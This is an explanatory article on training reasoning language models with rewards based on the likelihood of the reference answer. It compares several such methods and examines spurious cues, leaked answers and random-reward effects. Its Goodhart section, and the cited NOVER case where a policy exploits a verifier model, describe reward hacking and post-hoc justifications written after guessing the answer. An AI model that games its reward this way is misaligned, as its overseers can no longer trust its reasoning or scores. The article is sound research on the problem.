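# Rewarding reasoning by the likelihood of the reference answer: spurious cues, leaked answers and reward hacking

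## What is a likelihood reward, and why is it used?

A likelihood reward is a training signal for language models that reason in writing before they answer. It scores a piece of reasoning by how probable a known correct answer becomes when it follows that reasoning. Most such methods date from 2025 or later, and researchers built them for questions whose answers no program can check.

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model, called the *policy*, writes responses to a question, a reward function scores each response, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A response to the question $x$ consists of a *reasoning trace* $z$ and an answer $a$. The training data include a correct answer to each question, the *reference answer* $a^*$. In mathematics, a short program can compare $a$ with $a^*$ and return 1 if they match and 0 otherwise,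 and in programming, it can run the submitted code against tests. DeepSeek popularized training with rewards from such automatic checks through its R1 model in 2025.

Such programs often fail on free-form answers. A program that compares strings rejects "1.6" when the stored answer is "8/5", and an answer in law or biology can be worded correctly in far more ways than anyone can list. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checking errors, reports that rule-based checkers accept 86 to 93 percent of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35 to 58 percent on general science questions. A second language model can compare the answers instead. Zhou, Liu and colleagues object in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) that this requires a strong verifier model, takes up memory throughout training and lets the policy learn to exploit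 the verifier. *NOVER* (2025) describes such a case, in which the policy sketched only the first steps of a calculation and the verifier model finished it and gave the reward.

A likelihood reward replaces the comparison with the probability of $a^*$ after $z$, which the training program can compute because a language model gives a probability for any text in any context. Models trained this way have matched models trained with a verifier model on several general question sets.

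### Groups and advantages

Training algorithms seldom use the raw reward. For each question the policy writes several responses, often eight, which form a *rollout group*, and the algorithm compares their rewards with one another. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common scheme, response $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = (r_i - \bar r)\,/\,\sigma,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the $G$ responses in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their rewards.

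A positive advantage makes the tokens of that response more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit a model reads and writes.) The leave-one-out baseline is a simpler scheme that subtracts the average reward of the *other* responses and omits the division.

Only differences in reward within a group matter here, so if every response to a hard question fails the 0/1 check, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. A likelihood reward still produces a signal because probabilities almost always differ a little from one trace to the next. *GeneralThinker* (2026) gives this sparseness of 0/1 rewards as its reason for adding a likelihood reward. However, these small differences in probability drive the training whether or not they are related to the quality of the reasoning.

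### From a response to a number

The computation has five steps.

1. The policy writes a trace and then an answer, which it marks off with a tag or a `\boxed{}` command.
2. The training program cuts the answer off and keeps the trace $z$.
3. It puts the reference answer $a^*$ in the gap.
4. A model, the *scorer*, processes the whole sequence in a single pass. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program reads off the probability of the token of $a^*$ that stands there. This is *teacher forcing*: the scorer always has the correct beginning of the answer in front of it, and it samples nothing.
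5. The program combines these token probabilities into one number.

Scoring text takes far less time than generating it. In *NOVER*, the reward computation accounts for about 5 percent of training time. Zhou and colleagues note that the policy doesn't need to write an answer during training, because generation can stop where the answer would begin.

In step 2, cutting the trace right after the "<answer>" tag can leave a token sequence that the policy would never have produced, because a tokenizer may merge the tag's closing ">" with the character that follows. Zhou and colleagues therefore end the trace one character earlier, at "<answer", and found training unstable when they did not.

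The scorer is often the policy itself. NOVER instead uses a copy of the policy that lags behind it. Every 100 steps, the training program moves the copy's weights a tenth of the way towards the policy's. A frozen model can also be the scorer, but the policy becomes less like it as training continues.

### The variants

Write $p_t$ for the probability of the $t$-th token of the reference answer, given the question, the trace and the correct tokens before it. The reference answer has $n$ tokens, and its total probability after the trace is

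$$P(z) = \pi(a^* \mid x, z) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n .$$

Zhou and colleagues' method, VeriFree, uses $P(z)$ itself as the reward. An identity derived below justifies this choice by relating $P(z)$ to the ordinary 0/1 check. The reward works poorly for long answers. A 100-token answer in which every token has probability 0.9 has a total probability of about 0.00003, and differences between numbers that small barely change the policy. VeriFree therefore trains only on questions whose reference answers are shorter than seven tokens.

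Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the same 100-token answer scores about −10.5. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, recommend this reward, partly because language models already maximise it in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also finds log-probabilities more practical for long references. Some versions divide the sum by $n$. Within a group, this only rescales the rewards, because all the traces are scored against the same reference answer, but across the data set it gives long answers less weight.

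If a trace leads towards a synonym of the reference answer, one token of $a^*$ may become very improbable and make the whole product much smaller. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the token probabilities (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9), which differ only slightly in one token but whose products differ by a factor of five. RLPR instead uses the mean of the token probabilities, which hardly changes.

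RLPR then subtracts a baseline $b$, the mean token probability of the same answer with no trace, and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. The aim is to credit the trace only for raising the answer's probability, since the answer may already be likely given the question alone. But $b$ is the same for every response in a group, so the group comparison would cancel it anyway. *NOVER* proves this for its own perplexity reward and leaves the baseline out. In a group-relative scheme, the baseline therefore has an effect only through the clip, which gives zero to every trace that doesn't make the answer more likely than it is with no trace.

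NOVER starts from perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text; lower is better. It adjusts the perplexity of the reference answer for the length of the trace, $|z|$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\log P(z)}{n\,N(z)}\right), \qquad N(z) = \max(1,\; 1+\log |z|).$$

Raw perplexities varied so widely between questions that they made training unstable, so NOVER uses only each trace's rank within its group. For questions with an objectively correct answer, the best trace gets 1 and the others get 0; for open-ended tasks, the rewards fall in even steps from best to worst. The total also includes separate rewards for correct tags and for short traces, and a response with broken tags gets no likelihood reward. As a side effect of the formula, the longer of two traces that make $a^*$ equally probable has the lower perplexity and ranks higher, because the adjustment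 $N(z)$ grows with the length of the trace. The reward for short traces favors the shorter one.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents JEPO, which takes the log of the group's mean probability. Its target is the log of the policy's overall chance of producing $a^*$, averaged over every trace it might write. The plain log reward underestimates this target because it averages the logs of the single traces' probabilities, and by Jensen's inequality the average of logs is never greater than the log of the average. Averaging the probabilities of $G$ traces before taking the log narrows the gap, and more traces narrow it further. This yields one number for the whole group, so JEPO credits each trace with the change in that number when the trace is included rather than left out.

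The table applies each formula to the two sets of token probabilities from RLPR, treating them as a group of two 100-token traces.

| Reward | Formula | Score for (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) | Score for (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) | Reason for the form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | $P(z)$ | 0.0063 | 0.0315 | Equals the expected 0/1 exact-match reward | Zhou and colleagues |
| Log-probability | $\log P(z)$ | −5.07 | −3.46 | Does not vanish on long answers; matches pretraining | Kwiatkowski and colleagues |
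| Mean token probability (RLPR) | $\text{clip}\big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_t p_t - b,\,0,\,1\big)$ | 0.537 before subtracting $b$ | 0.550 before subtracting $b$ | One improbable token does little damage | Yu and colleagues |
| Ranked perplexity (NOVER) | rank of $\text{PPL}(z)$ in the group | 1.35, second place | 1.23, first place | Keeps the reward on a fixed scale | *NOVER* |
| Log of the group mean (JEPO) | $\log \tfrac{1}{G}\sum_i P(z_i)$, minus the same without $z$ | −0.51 | +1.10 | Closer to the log of the overall success rate | Tang and colleagues |

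All five score the second trace higher, but by different margins. On other examples, the mean token probability reverses the order.

### Why the plain probability equals an exact-match check

Fix a trace $z$ and let the policy sample an answer $a$ after it. Give a reward of 1 if $a$ is the same string as $a^*$, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathbf{1}\{a=a^*\}\big] = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}\{a=a^*\} = \pi(a^* \mid x,z) = P(z),$$

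because every term of the sum except one is zero. Averaged over traces, the 0/1 reward and the probability reward are therefore the same function of the policy's parameters, and two identical functions have the same gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[P(z)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid x,z)\big)\Big].$$

The first term makes traces more likely in proportion to their reward. The second trains the policy to write $a^*$ after the trace, also weighted by $P(z)$.

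In practice the algorithm estimates this gradient from samples, and here the probability has an advantage. Suppose $P(z)=0.3$. A 0/1 check on one sampled answer returns 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, a variance of 0.21 for the very same trace, while the probability reward returns 0.3 every time. In general, if $g_{0/1}$ and $g_P$ are the two single-sample estimates of the gradient, $g_P$ is the average of $g_{0/1}$ over the answers the policy might have sampled, and the law of total variance gives

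$$\text{Var}(g_{0/1}) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\text{Var}(g_{0/1} \mid z)\big] + \text{Var}(g_P) \;\geq\; \text{Var}(g_P).$$

Tang and colleagues prove the same result with leave-one-out baselines, which VeriFree uses. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which breaks the exact equality because the expected value of a ratio is not the ratio of the expected values.

One of the identity's two conditions is that "correct" means matching the one stored string. To credit every acceptable wording, the program would have to add up the probabilities of all of them, and Tang and colleagues point out that it usually cannot list them. Zhou and colleagues added known equivalent answers in mathematics and saw a slight improvement. Gupta and Joshi see the method as a tradeoff, in which the trainer avoids a verifier model's mistake of accepting wrong answers but takes on exact match's mistake of rejecting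 right ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) proposes a softer match, which rewards a generated answer according to how likely the reference answer is given that answer.

The scorer must also be the current policy. With a frozen or delayed scorer, $P(z)$ is the exact-match rate of a different model that writes the answer after the policy's trace.

Where both conditions hold, the identity means that a trace can earn a higher reward only by making the policy more likely to write the reference string, which a 0/1 check would also reward. VeriFree is therefore no better than a 0/1 check at distinguishing a sound derivation from a lucky guess.

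### Why the other variants lack the identity

The expected value of any reward on a sampled answer is a weighted sum of answer probabilities. $\log P(z)$ is not such a sum, so no reward on sampled answers has it as an expected value. The two kinds of reward can therefore rank policies differently. Suppose one policy always writes traces with $P(z)=0.5$, while another writes traces with 0.98 half the time and 0.1 the other half. The second policy matches the reference more often, 54 percent against 50, but its average log-probability is lower, −1.16 against −0.69, because the logarithm heavily penalizes the traces with 0.1.

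The log reward also changes the weight on the second term of the gradient from $P(z)$ to 1. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a trace that ends in "a total of 7 apples" when the correct answer is 6. The log reward still trains the policy at full strength to write 6 after that trace, whereas VeriFree does so only weakly because $P(z)$ is small. The researchers hypothesize that training at full strength on such traces teaches the policy to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning.

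JEPO stays closer to exact match. With many traces per group, its objective approaches the log of the policy's success rate $s$ on a question. The gradient of $\log s$ is the gradient of $s$ divided by $s$, so each question's gradient has the same direction as under exact match, but hard questions count for more. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out this weighting for ordinary 0/1 rewards. A question the policy solves 1 percent of the time gets a weight of 100, and one it solves half the time gets a weight of 2.

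The mean token probability departs further from the probability of the whole answer, since it can reverse the order of two traces. For a two-token reference answer, a trace that gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a mean of 0.5, and a trace that gives them 0.4 and 0.4 has a mean of 0.4. Their chances of producing the whole answer are 9 percent and 16 percent. The mean measures the share of tokens the policy would get right if someone corrected it after every token. That is a reasonable goal when wording varies, but a trace can score well by making the easy tokens of an answer more certain while the decisive one stays wrong.

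### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, this failure is called *reward hacking*, where the policy raises the measured reward without achieving what the designers wanted it to measure. Designers use likelihood rewards to improve reasoning, but these rewards measure the probability of the reference answer.

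A *spurious cue* is any feature of the text that raises this probability without supporting the truth of the answer. Lexical cues come from wording. For example, a trace may happen to use the reference answer's rare words, which makes them easier to predict. Formatting cues come from layout and length, such as a closing phrase that is almost always followed by a short number. An answer-leaking cue is the reference answer, or a plain hint of it, in a trace that does not derive it. Such a leak is easy to produce when the model that wrote the trace was given the answer.

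## How closely does the reward follow correctness?

In group-relative training, a likelihood reward works as intended if correct responses to a question tend to score higher than incorrect ones. Researchers have tested this directly, by comparing scores with human judgments, and indirectly, by measuring models' accuracy after training on the reward.

### Scores compared with human judgments

Yu and colleagues directly tested RLPR, the reward that averages the token probabilities of the reference answer. They took questions from WebInstruct, which covers many subjects, and DeepScaleR, which contains mathematics problems. An existing reasoning model wrote eight responses to each question, and human annotators marked each response as correct or incorrect. The researchers kept 50 random questions per collection, each with both correct and incorrect responses.

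They measured the ranking with ROC-AUC. For one question, if each correct response is paired with each incorrect one, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the correct response scores higher, with ties counting as half. If three of the eight responses are correct, there are 15 pairs, and a reward that orders 12 of them correctly has an AUC of 0.8. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure suits group-relative training, which also compares only responses to the same question, but the advantages depend on the size of the score differences, which AUC ignores.

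A rule-based checker scored 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on general questions. General-Verifier, a model trained to compare answers, scored 0.92 on mathematics and 0.69 on general questions. The probability reward beat General-Verifier by at least 2 percent on mathematics and 20 percent on general questions, where it therefore scored above 0.8. On both sets of questions, averaging the token probabilities ranked responses better than multiplying them.

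The rule-based checker's AUC is low partly because it returns only 0 or 1, so many responses tie. The AUC of such a checker is the average of the share of correct responses it accepts and the share of incorrect responses it rejects. If it never accepted a wrong answer, an AUC of 0.61 would mean that it accepted only 22 percent of the right ones. Yu and colleagues name rejecting right answers as its main flaw. A probability-based reward can still score an unusually worded right answer above a wrong one.

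The advantage over the trained verifier held even when the scorer was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. A model this small is probably picking up the conclusion the trace has already reached rather than checking difficult reasoning, since a trace ending in "so the total is 7" makes 7 much more probable than any other number. The test is therefore good evidence that the reward can replace an answer checker, but weaker evidence about reasoning, because the annotators judged each response as a whole and a flawed derivation may still end in the right answer.

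Yu and colleagues also checked whether the reward depends on a response's length or its entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was while writing. They computed the rank correlation of each with the reward within each question. The correlations averaged −0.060 for length and 0.059 for entropy, and only 8 percent of questions gave a statistically significant correlation, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. With eight responses per question, though, a correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be significant, so the test would miss moderate effects on single questions.

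The result also doesn't hold for every likelihood reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 mathematics questions from a small model in Meta's open Llama family. Among traces for the same question, longer ones tended to have a lower log-probability reward but a slightly higher plain probability reward.

A larger limitation is that the labeled responses came from a model that had not been trained on this reward. Suppose one trace in 1,000 contains a phrase that raises the score without making the answer right. The 400 labeled responses from one collection would probably contain no such trace, and a single one would barely change the AUC. But RLPR's main training run samples 6,144 responses at every step (eight for each of 768 questions), so about six would contain the phrase. Each time the phrase lifts a response above its group's average, the update makes the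 phrase more common. A high AUC before training shows that the reward is a good signal at the start, but it may not remain one once the policy has adapted to the reward.

### Accuracy after training

Yu and colleagues used RLPR to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 77,000 non-mathematical questions. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks, four of general reasoning and three of mathematics, rose from 40.9 to 53.6 percent. The model reached 52.6 percent when trained on the same questions with a rule-based 0/1 reward. General Reasoner, which uses a trained verifier, scored 52.0 percent, and their reproduction of VeriFree scored 49.4 percent. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, RLPR raised accuracy from 63 to 78 percent.

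Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the rewards under more uniform conditions, training two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on the short-answer problems of MATH and DeepScaleR. They tested seven methods: a 0/1 exact-match reward, the plain probability, the mean token probability, the log-probability with and without division by answer length, JEPO, and supervised training on the reference answers with no reasoning trace. On long answers, the models learned almost nothing from the plain probability. Each table entry gives the percentage of correct answers first under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token, and then under sampling, where it draws each token according to its probability. The table omits JEPO because the researchers ran it only with groups of four traces, while the reinforcement learning results shown use groups of 32.

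| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 / 10.8 | 21.2 / 16.6 | 10.1 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 11.0 |
| Supervised, no trace | 14.4 / 10.0 | 18.3 / 12.0 | 9.9 / 5.1 | 11.5 / 6.5 |
| 0/1 exact match | 42.7 / 41.4 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 38.6 |
| Probability | 44.2 / 41.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 38.7 / 36.8 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 / 38.4 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 |
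| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 | 56.8 / 44.2 | 32.4 / 18.0 | 37.9 / 25.8 |
| Log-probability per token | 43.7 / 34.8 | 56.1 / 42.5 | 32.2 / 18.3 | 38.1 / 25.8 |

Under greedy decoding, models trained with likelihood rewards did as well as or slightly better than models trained with the 0/1 reward. Most of the differences were small, and two runs of the same method sometimes differed by more than two points. Models trained without a reasoning trace did far worse, so the gains depend on the reasoning and not just on practice at writing answers.

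Under sampling, the log-probability reward falls well behind. The reason is that it favors hedging. Suppose a trace leaves two possible answers, and in such cases the first is right 60 percent of the time. Let the policy give the first answer probability $q$ and the second $1-q$. The two rewards then have the expected values

$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6\log q + 0.4\log(1-q).$$

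The plain probability, on the left, is highest at $q=1$, where the policy always gives the first answer. The log-probability, on the right, is highest at $q=0.6$, where the policy's probability of giving the first answer equals the probability that this answer is correct. Greedy decoding picks the first answer in both cases and is right 60 percent of the time. Sampling is also right 60 percent of the time at $q=1$, but only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52$ percent of the time at $q=0.6$.

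The measured perplexities fit this account. For Llama on MATH, the perplexity of the reference answers was 2.2 after log-probability training, 7.1 after probability training and 13.9 after 0/1 training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that a model trained on log-probabilities keeps some probability on every plausible answer, so it is rarely fully confident in a wrong one. The gap under sampling therefore reflects how the model spreads its probability over final answers more than how well it reasons, and greedy decoding removes most of the gap. In the runs with groups of four, JEPO's sampled accuracy was between that of log-probability training and that of probability training in all four settings. JEPO averages the probabilities over the group before taking the log, so one confidently wrong trace lowers the reward only slightly if another trace reaches the answer.

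### Random rewards also raise scores

Better benchmark scores after training do not by themselves show that the likelihood reward carries information about correctness. If the differences in likelihood within a group were pure noise, training on them would amount to training on random rewards, and random rewards can also raise scores. In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by a coin toss. After 300 steps, its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points, from 49.4 to 70.8 percent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a *wrong* label raised it by 24.1.

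The effect depended heavily on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which Yu and colleagues used, also improved when the reward checked only the answer's format or favored wrong answers. Llama models and OLMo, a family of fully open models, mostly stayed flat or got worse under such rewards. The effect also depended on the benchmark, and true rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. A gain measured only with a Qwen model on an older mathematics benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reward follows correctness.

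### Why random rewards can help

Shao and colleagues suspect a side effect of *clipping*, a safeguard in GRPO. Once a token's probability has moved a set fraction, often 20 percent, above or below its old value, clipping stops updates from pushing it further in that direction. With random advantages, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average between these limits. Beyond a limit, only pushes back toward the old value remain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with an old probability of 0.85. Its lower limit is 0.68, but its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can restrain this token only when it falls. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping restrains it in both directions. On balance, clipping makes the model's high-probability behavior even more likely.

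Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, it did so in 65 percent of its responses to MATH-500. Those responses were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6 percent. Shao and colleagues also raised accuracy by 15 points without training, by making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." When they switched clipping off, random rewards no longer improved accuracy reliably, and it drifted up or down by chance.

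Wu and colleagues blame *contamination*, the presence of benchmark problems in the data on which a model was first trained. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released later, both models scored zero. When the researchers trained on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, correct rewards gave steady improvement but random rewards did not. They also found that wrapping questions in the official chat format lowered the base Qwen models' MATH-500 scores by 20 points or more, so part of the apparent gain from training only reversed this drop.

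Later experiments suggest that neither explanation is complete. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derive a bound on the clipping effect and conclude that it is too small to teach the model anything by itself. They report gains from random rewards in Llama models too, and propose that strong models benefit because they write few wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems, which contamination cannot easily explain. They also took an earlier and a later checkpoint from the original training of one OLMo model and trained both on the same two sets of stored responses, with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained an average of 4.5 points from one set and 13.7 from the other, while the earlier one gained 0.6 and 2.9. The number of wrongly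 rewarded responses was the same for both checkpoints, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. But on each of these accounts, training can raise a score by drawing out abilities the model already had, with little or no help from the reward. Scores could rise in the same way under a likelihood reward.

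### Results on Llama and Gemma

Results on other model families partly address this worry. RLPR raised the seven-benchmark average of Llama3.1-8B by 6.4 points, to 42.3 percent, and that of Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, by 6.1 points, to 26.0 percent. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards mostly fail on Llama models, so a gain there is better evidence than a gain on Qwen. Llama also improved on all seven benchmarks, whereas more than 40 percent of Gemma's total gain came from the one benchmark drawn from the same collection as the training questions.

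RLPR also beat the rule-based 0/1 reward on both models, by 3.8 points for Llama and 0.7 for Gemma, but here the gain could come partly from different training settings. For the 0/1 runs, Yu and colleagues switched off the filter that drops uninformative questions, because it would have removed over 90 percent of the data, and made one update per batch instead of four. The 90 percent figure supports one argument for likelihood rewards, since it means that the 0/1 reward gave all eight responses the same score on most questions.

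In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, Llama's greedy accuracy on MATH rose from 17 to about 43 percent, but much of the rise may come from learning to present answers in the required format. Their scoring required a specific format and an exact match. Shao and colleagues measured 36.8 percent for the same untrained model on MATH-500, a sample of the MATH test problems. These requirements don't affect Kwiatkowski and colleagues' comparison between rewards, because they applied to every method.

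Random rewards can sometimes improve Llama models too. Besides Chen and colleagues' results, Mao and colleagues found that random rewards could improve an OLMo checkpoint even when the questions were strings of random tokens, as long as they came with an instruction to solve a math problem. They saw the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing a benchmark that passes the contamination test doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the truncated questions from Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, yet *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) lists Minerva among the benchmarks whose scores changed most under spurious rewards. RLPR's 19-point gain on Minerva with Qwen2.5-7B is therefore hard to interpret.

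The direct remedy is to train the same model on the same questions with random rewards, but neither Yu and colleagues nor Kwiatkowski and colleagues include such a run. One run would not be enough, because the outcomes vary so much. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points, while the best run went from 13.5 to 80 percent. In *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, Gao (2026) argues, mainly from a simulation, that researchers also need a control that rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. This control matters because its gains can come close to those from true rewards. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answers, without using any reference answers, the model gained 27.1 points, only two points less than with true rewards.

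## Why can text make the right answer more probable without supporting it?

Likelihood rewards measure how well a trace predicts the reference answer. A sound argument predicts its conclusion, but so does a good deal of text that contains no argument. The *likelihood gain* of a trace expresses the prediction as a number:

$$\Delta(z) = \log p(a^* \mid x, z) - \log p(a^* \mid x).$$

Here $p$ is the scorer's probability, and the second term uses the question with no trace. A gain of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means the trace doubled the answer's probability. The gain cannot exceed $-\log p(a^* \mid x)$, which it reaches when the trace makes the answer certain. All traces in a rollout group share the second term, so the difference in gain between two traces equals the difference in the log-probability they give the answer.

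The likelihood gain differs from the model's confidence. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can become more certain of its answer without the valid answers becoming more probable. In its tests on sixteen open models, growing certainty was an unreliable sign of progress toward the right answer in models that had only been pretrained, and generally a better one after further training. The likelihood gain avoids this problem because confidence in a wrong answer lowers it. But a text can still make the right answer more probable without giving any reason for it.

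Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, measured how large this effect can be. They used StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions with relevant facts for each. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the facts include that he is a person and that people can ride horses. The researchers trained a small model to predict the answers with and without such explanations and computed the average gain. The facts alone gave a gain of 0.121. The bare sentence "The answer is True" (or "False") gave 0.673, close to the 0.69 gained by going from an even chance to certainty. Rewording the question and its answer as a statement gave 0.505. The facts followed by the bare sentence also gave 0.673, so adding the facts made no difference. Because the researchers trained a separate predictor on each kind of explanation, it could learn to rely on the stated answer. An untrained scorer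 might respond less strongly.

### How a trace affects its score

A trace can affect the score through its argument, its vocabulary, its format and any statement of the answer. The scorer outputs only a probability, which combines all these effects. If the trace consists of the parts $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the gain is the sum of the changes that the parts produce in turn:

$$\Delta(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log \frac{p(a^* \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_k)}{p(a^* \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1})}.$$

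This sum divides the gain among stretches of text, but it does not separate the argument's share of the gain from the rest. For example, the sentence "so 17 × 6 = 102" completes an argument, sets a format and states the answer.

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, draw a causal diagram for a related kind of reward, the process reward model, which learns from labeled examples to score reasoning steps. In their account, annotators tend to give higher scores to steps with a certain style, length or stock phrasing. These features also shape the steps that models write, so they are confounders, common causes that make reasoning and score look more closely related than they are. A likelihood reward has no annotators, and a stock phrase raises the score by actually changing the scorer's prediction. Such features therefore affect the probability as genuinely as the argument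 does, and the argument's effect is the one that should count only because the designers want to reward reasoning.

### An example: 17 × 6

An invented example shows how close the scores can be. The question is "What is 17 × 6?", and without a trace, the scorer gives the reference answer, 102, a probability of 0.20. The last column shows the GRPO advantages of the four traces under the log-probability reward, computed as one rollout group.

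| Trace | $p(102)$ | Gain | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation: "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, so 102" | 0.95 | 1.56 | +0.64 |
| Bare statement: "The answer is 102" | 0.93 | 1.54 | +0.59 |
| Faulty arithmetic: "10 × 6 = 50 and 7 × 6 = 52, so 102" | 0.90 | 1.50 | +0.51 |
| Format only: "I will give a three-digit number" | 0.35 | 0.56 | −1.73 |

The derivation and the bare statement differ by 0.02. The largest possible gain here is $-\log 0.20 = 1.61$, and any text that makes the answer nearly certain gains almost that much, whether or not it supports the answer. If the group contained only the first two traces, GRPO would divide by their tiny standard deviation and give them advantages of +1 and −1. That would help if derivations always scored slightly higher, but a small change of wording could reverse the order.

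Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested a close counterpart of this example on grade-school word problems. The main tests used Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Liu took solutions that had led to correct answers, changed some of their numbers and let the model write the final answer. When Liu corrupted the intermediate numbers but left the right final number in place, Qwen still answered correctly every time and Llama 99 percent of the time. When the steps were correct but the final number was wrong, they were right only 8 percent of the time. The surrounding words also mattered. The two models copied a wrong number X in 89 and 88 percent of cases when it appeared in "the answer is X", but in only 21 and 34 percent when it appeared in "Note: X".

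A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rejected most wrong numbers but still depended heavily on seeing the right one. When all the other numbers were wrong, leaving the right answer in the text raised their accuracy by 94 and 80 points, respectively. Liu recorded the answers the models generated, not the probability of the reference answer, but models generate answers from the same predicted probabilities. A larger scorer may therefore resist false statements but still accept true ones without a sound argument.

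### Why guessing does not pay

The example omits how the policy came to write "102". In ordinary training the policy has not seen the reference answer, so to state the answer without working it out, it must guess. Suppose it guesses 102 one time in five, and a wrong guess leaves 102 with a probability of 0.01. Using the plain probability as the reward, its average is

$$0.2 \times 0.93 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.194,$$

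about the same as the 0.20 it would get with no trace. If it does the multiplication instead and gets it right nine times in ten, its average is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.856$. Training therefore favors doing the multiplication.

This holds generally under the exact-match identity, because the average reward then equals the policy's rate of producing the reference answer. The average reward for a bare guess is just its chance of being right. Stating guesses more firmly raises the reward for right ones and lowers it for wrong ones. Faulty arithmetic gets a reward of 0.90 when its errors happen to cancel, but they seldom do, so routinely careless calculation lowers the average. Even the reward for the format phrase reflects accuracy, since a policy that writes the phrase and then answers 102 in 35 percent of cases is right more often than one that answers 102 in 20 percent.

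This is a strong defense of likelihood rewards, but it covers only the answer. Under the identity, the plain probability reward is faithful to outcomes but measures reasoning only by its effect on them. If sound and unsound reasoning reach the right answer equally often, the policy has no incentive to favor sound reasoning. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis, makes the same point about outcome rewards in general. It describes a low-effort strategy in which a model first guesses or recalls the answer and then writes a plausible justification that played no part in finding it.

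### How often right answers come with bad reasoning

How much this matters depends on how often correct answers come with unsound reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16 percent) contained a false step. They counted any false claim, whether or not the answer depended on it. The count is uncertain because the human reviewers and a separate review by language models agreed on whether a solution contained an error in only 79 percent of the cases they both covered.

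Invalid traces can become more common among correct answers as problems get harder. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports experiments with a model trained on synthetic arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. Among correct answers, the share with an invalid trace was 0.5 percent for problems of 15 operations, 7.5 percent for 20 and 31.6 percent for 23. Training for twice as long did not change this pattern.

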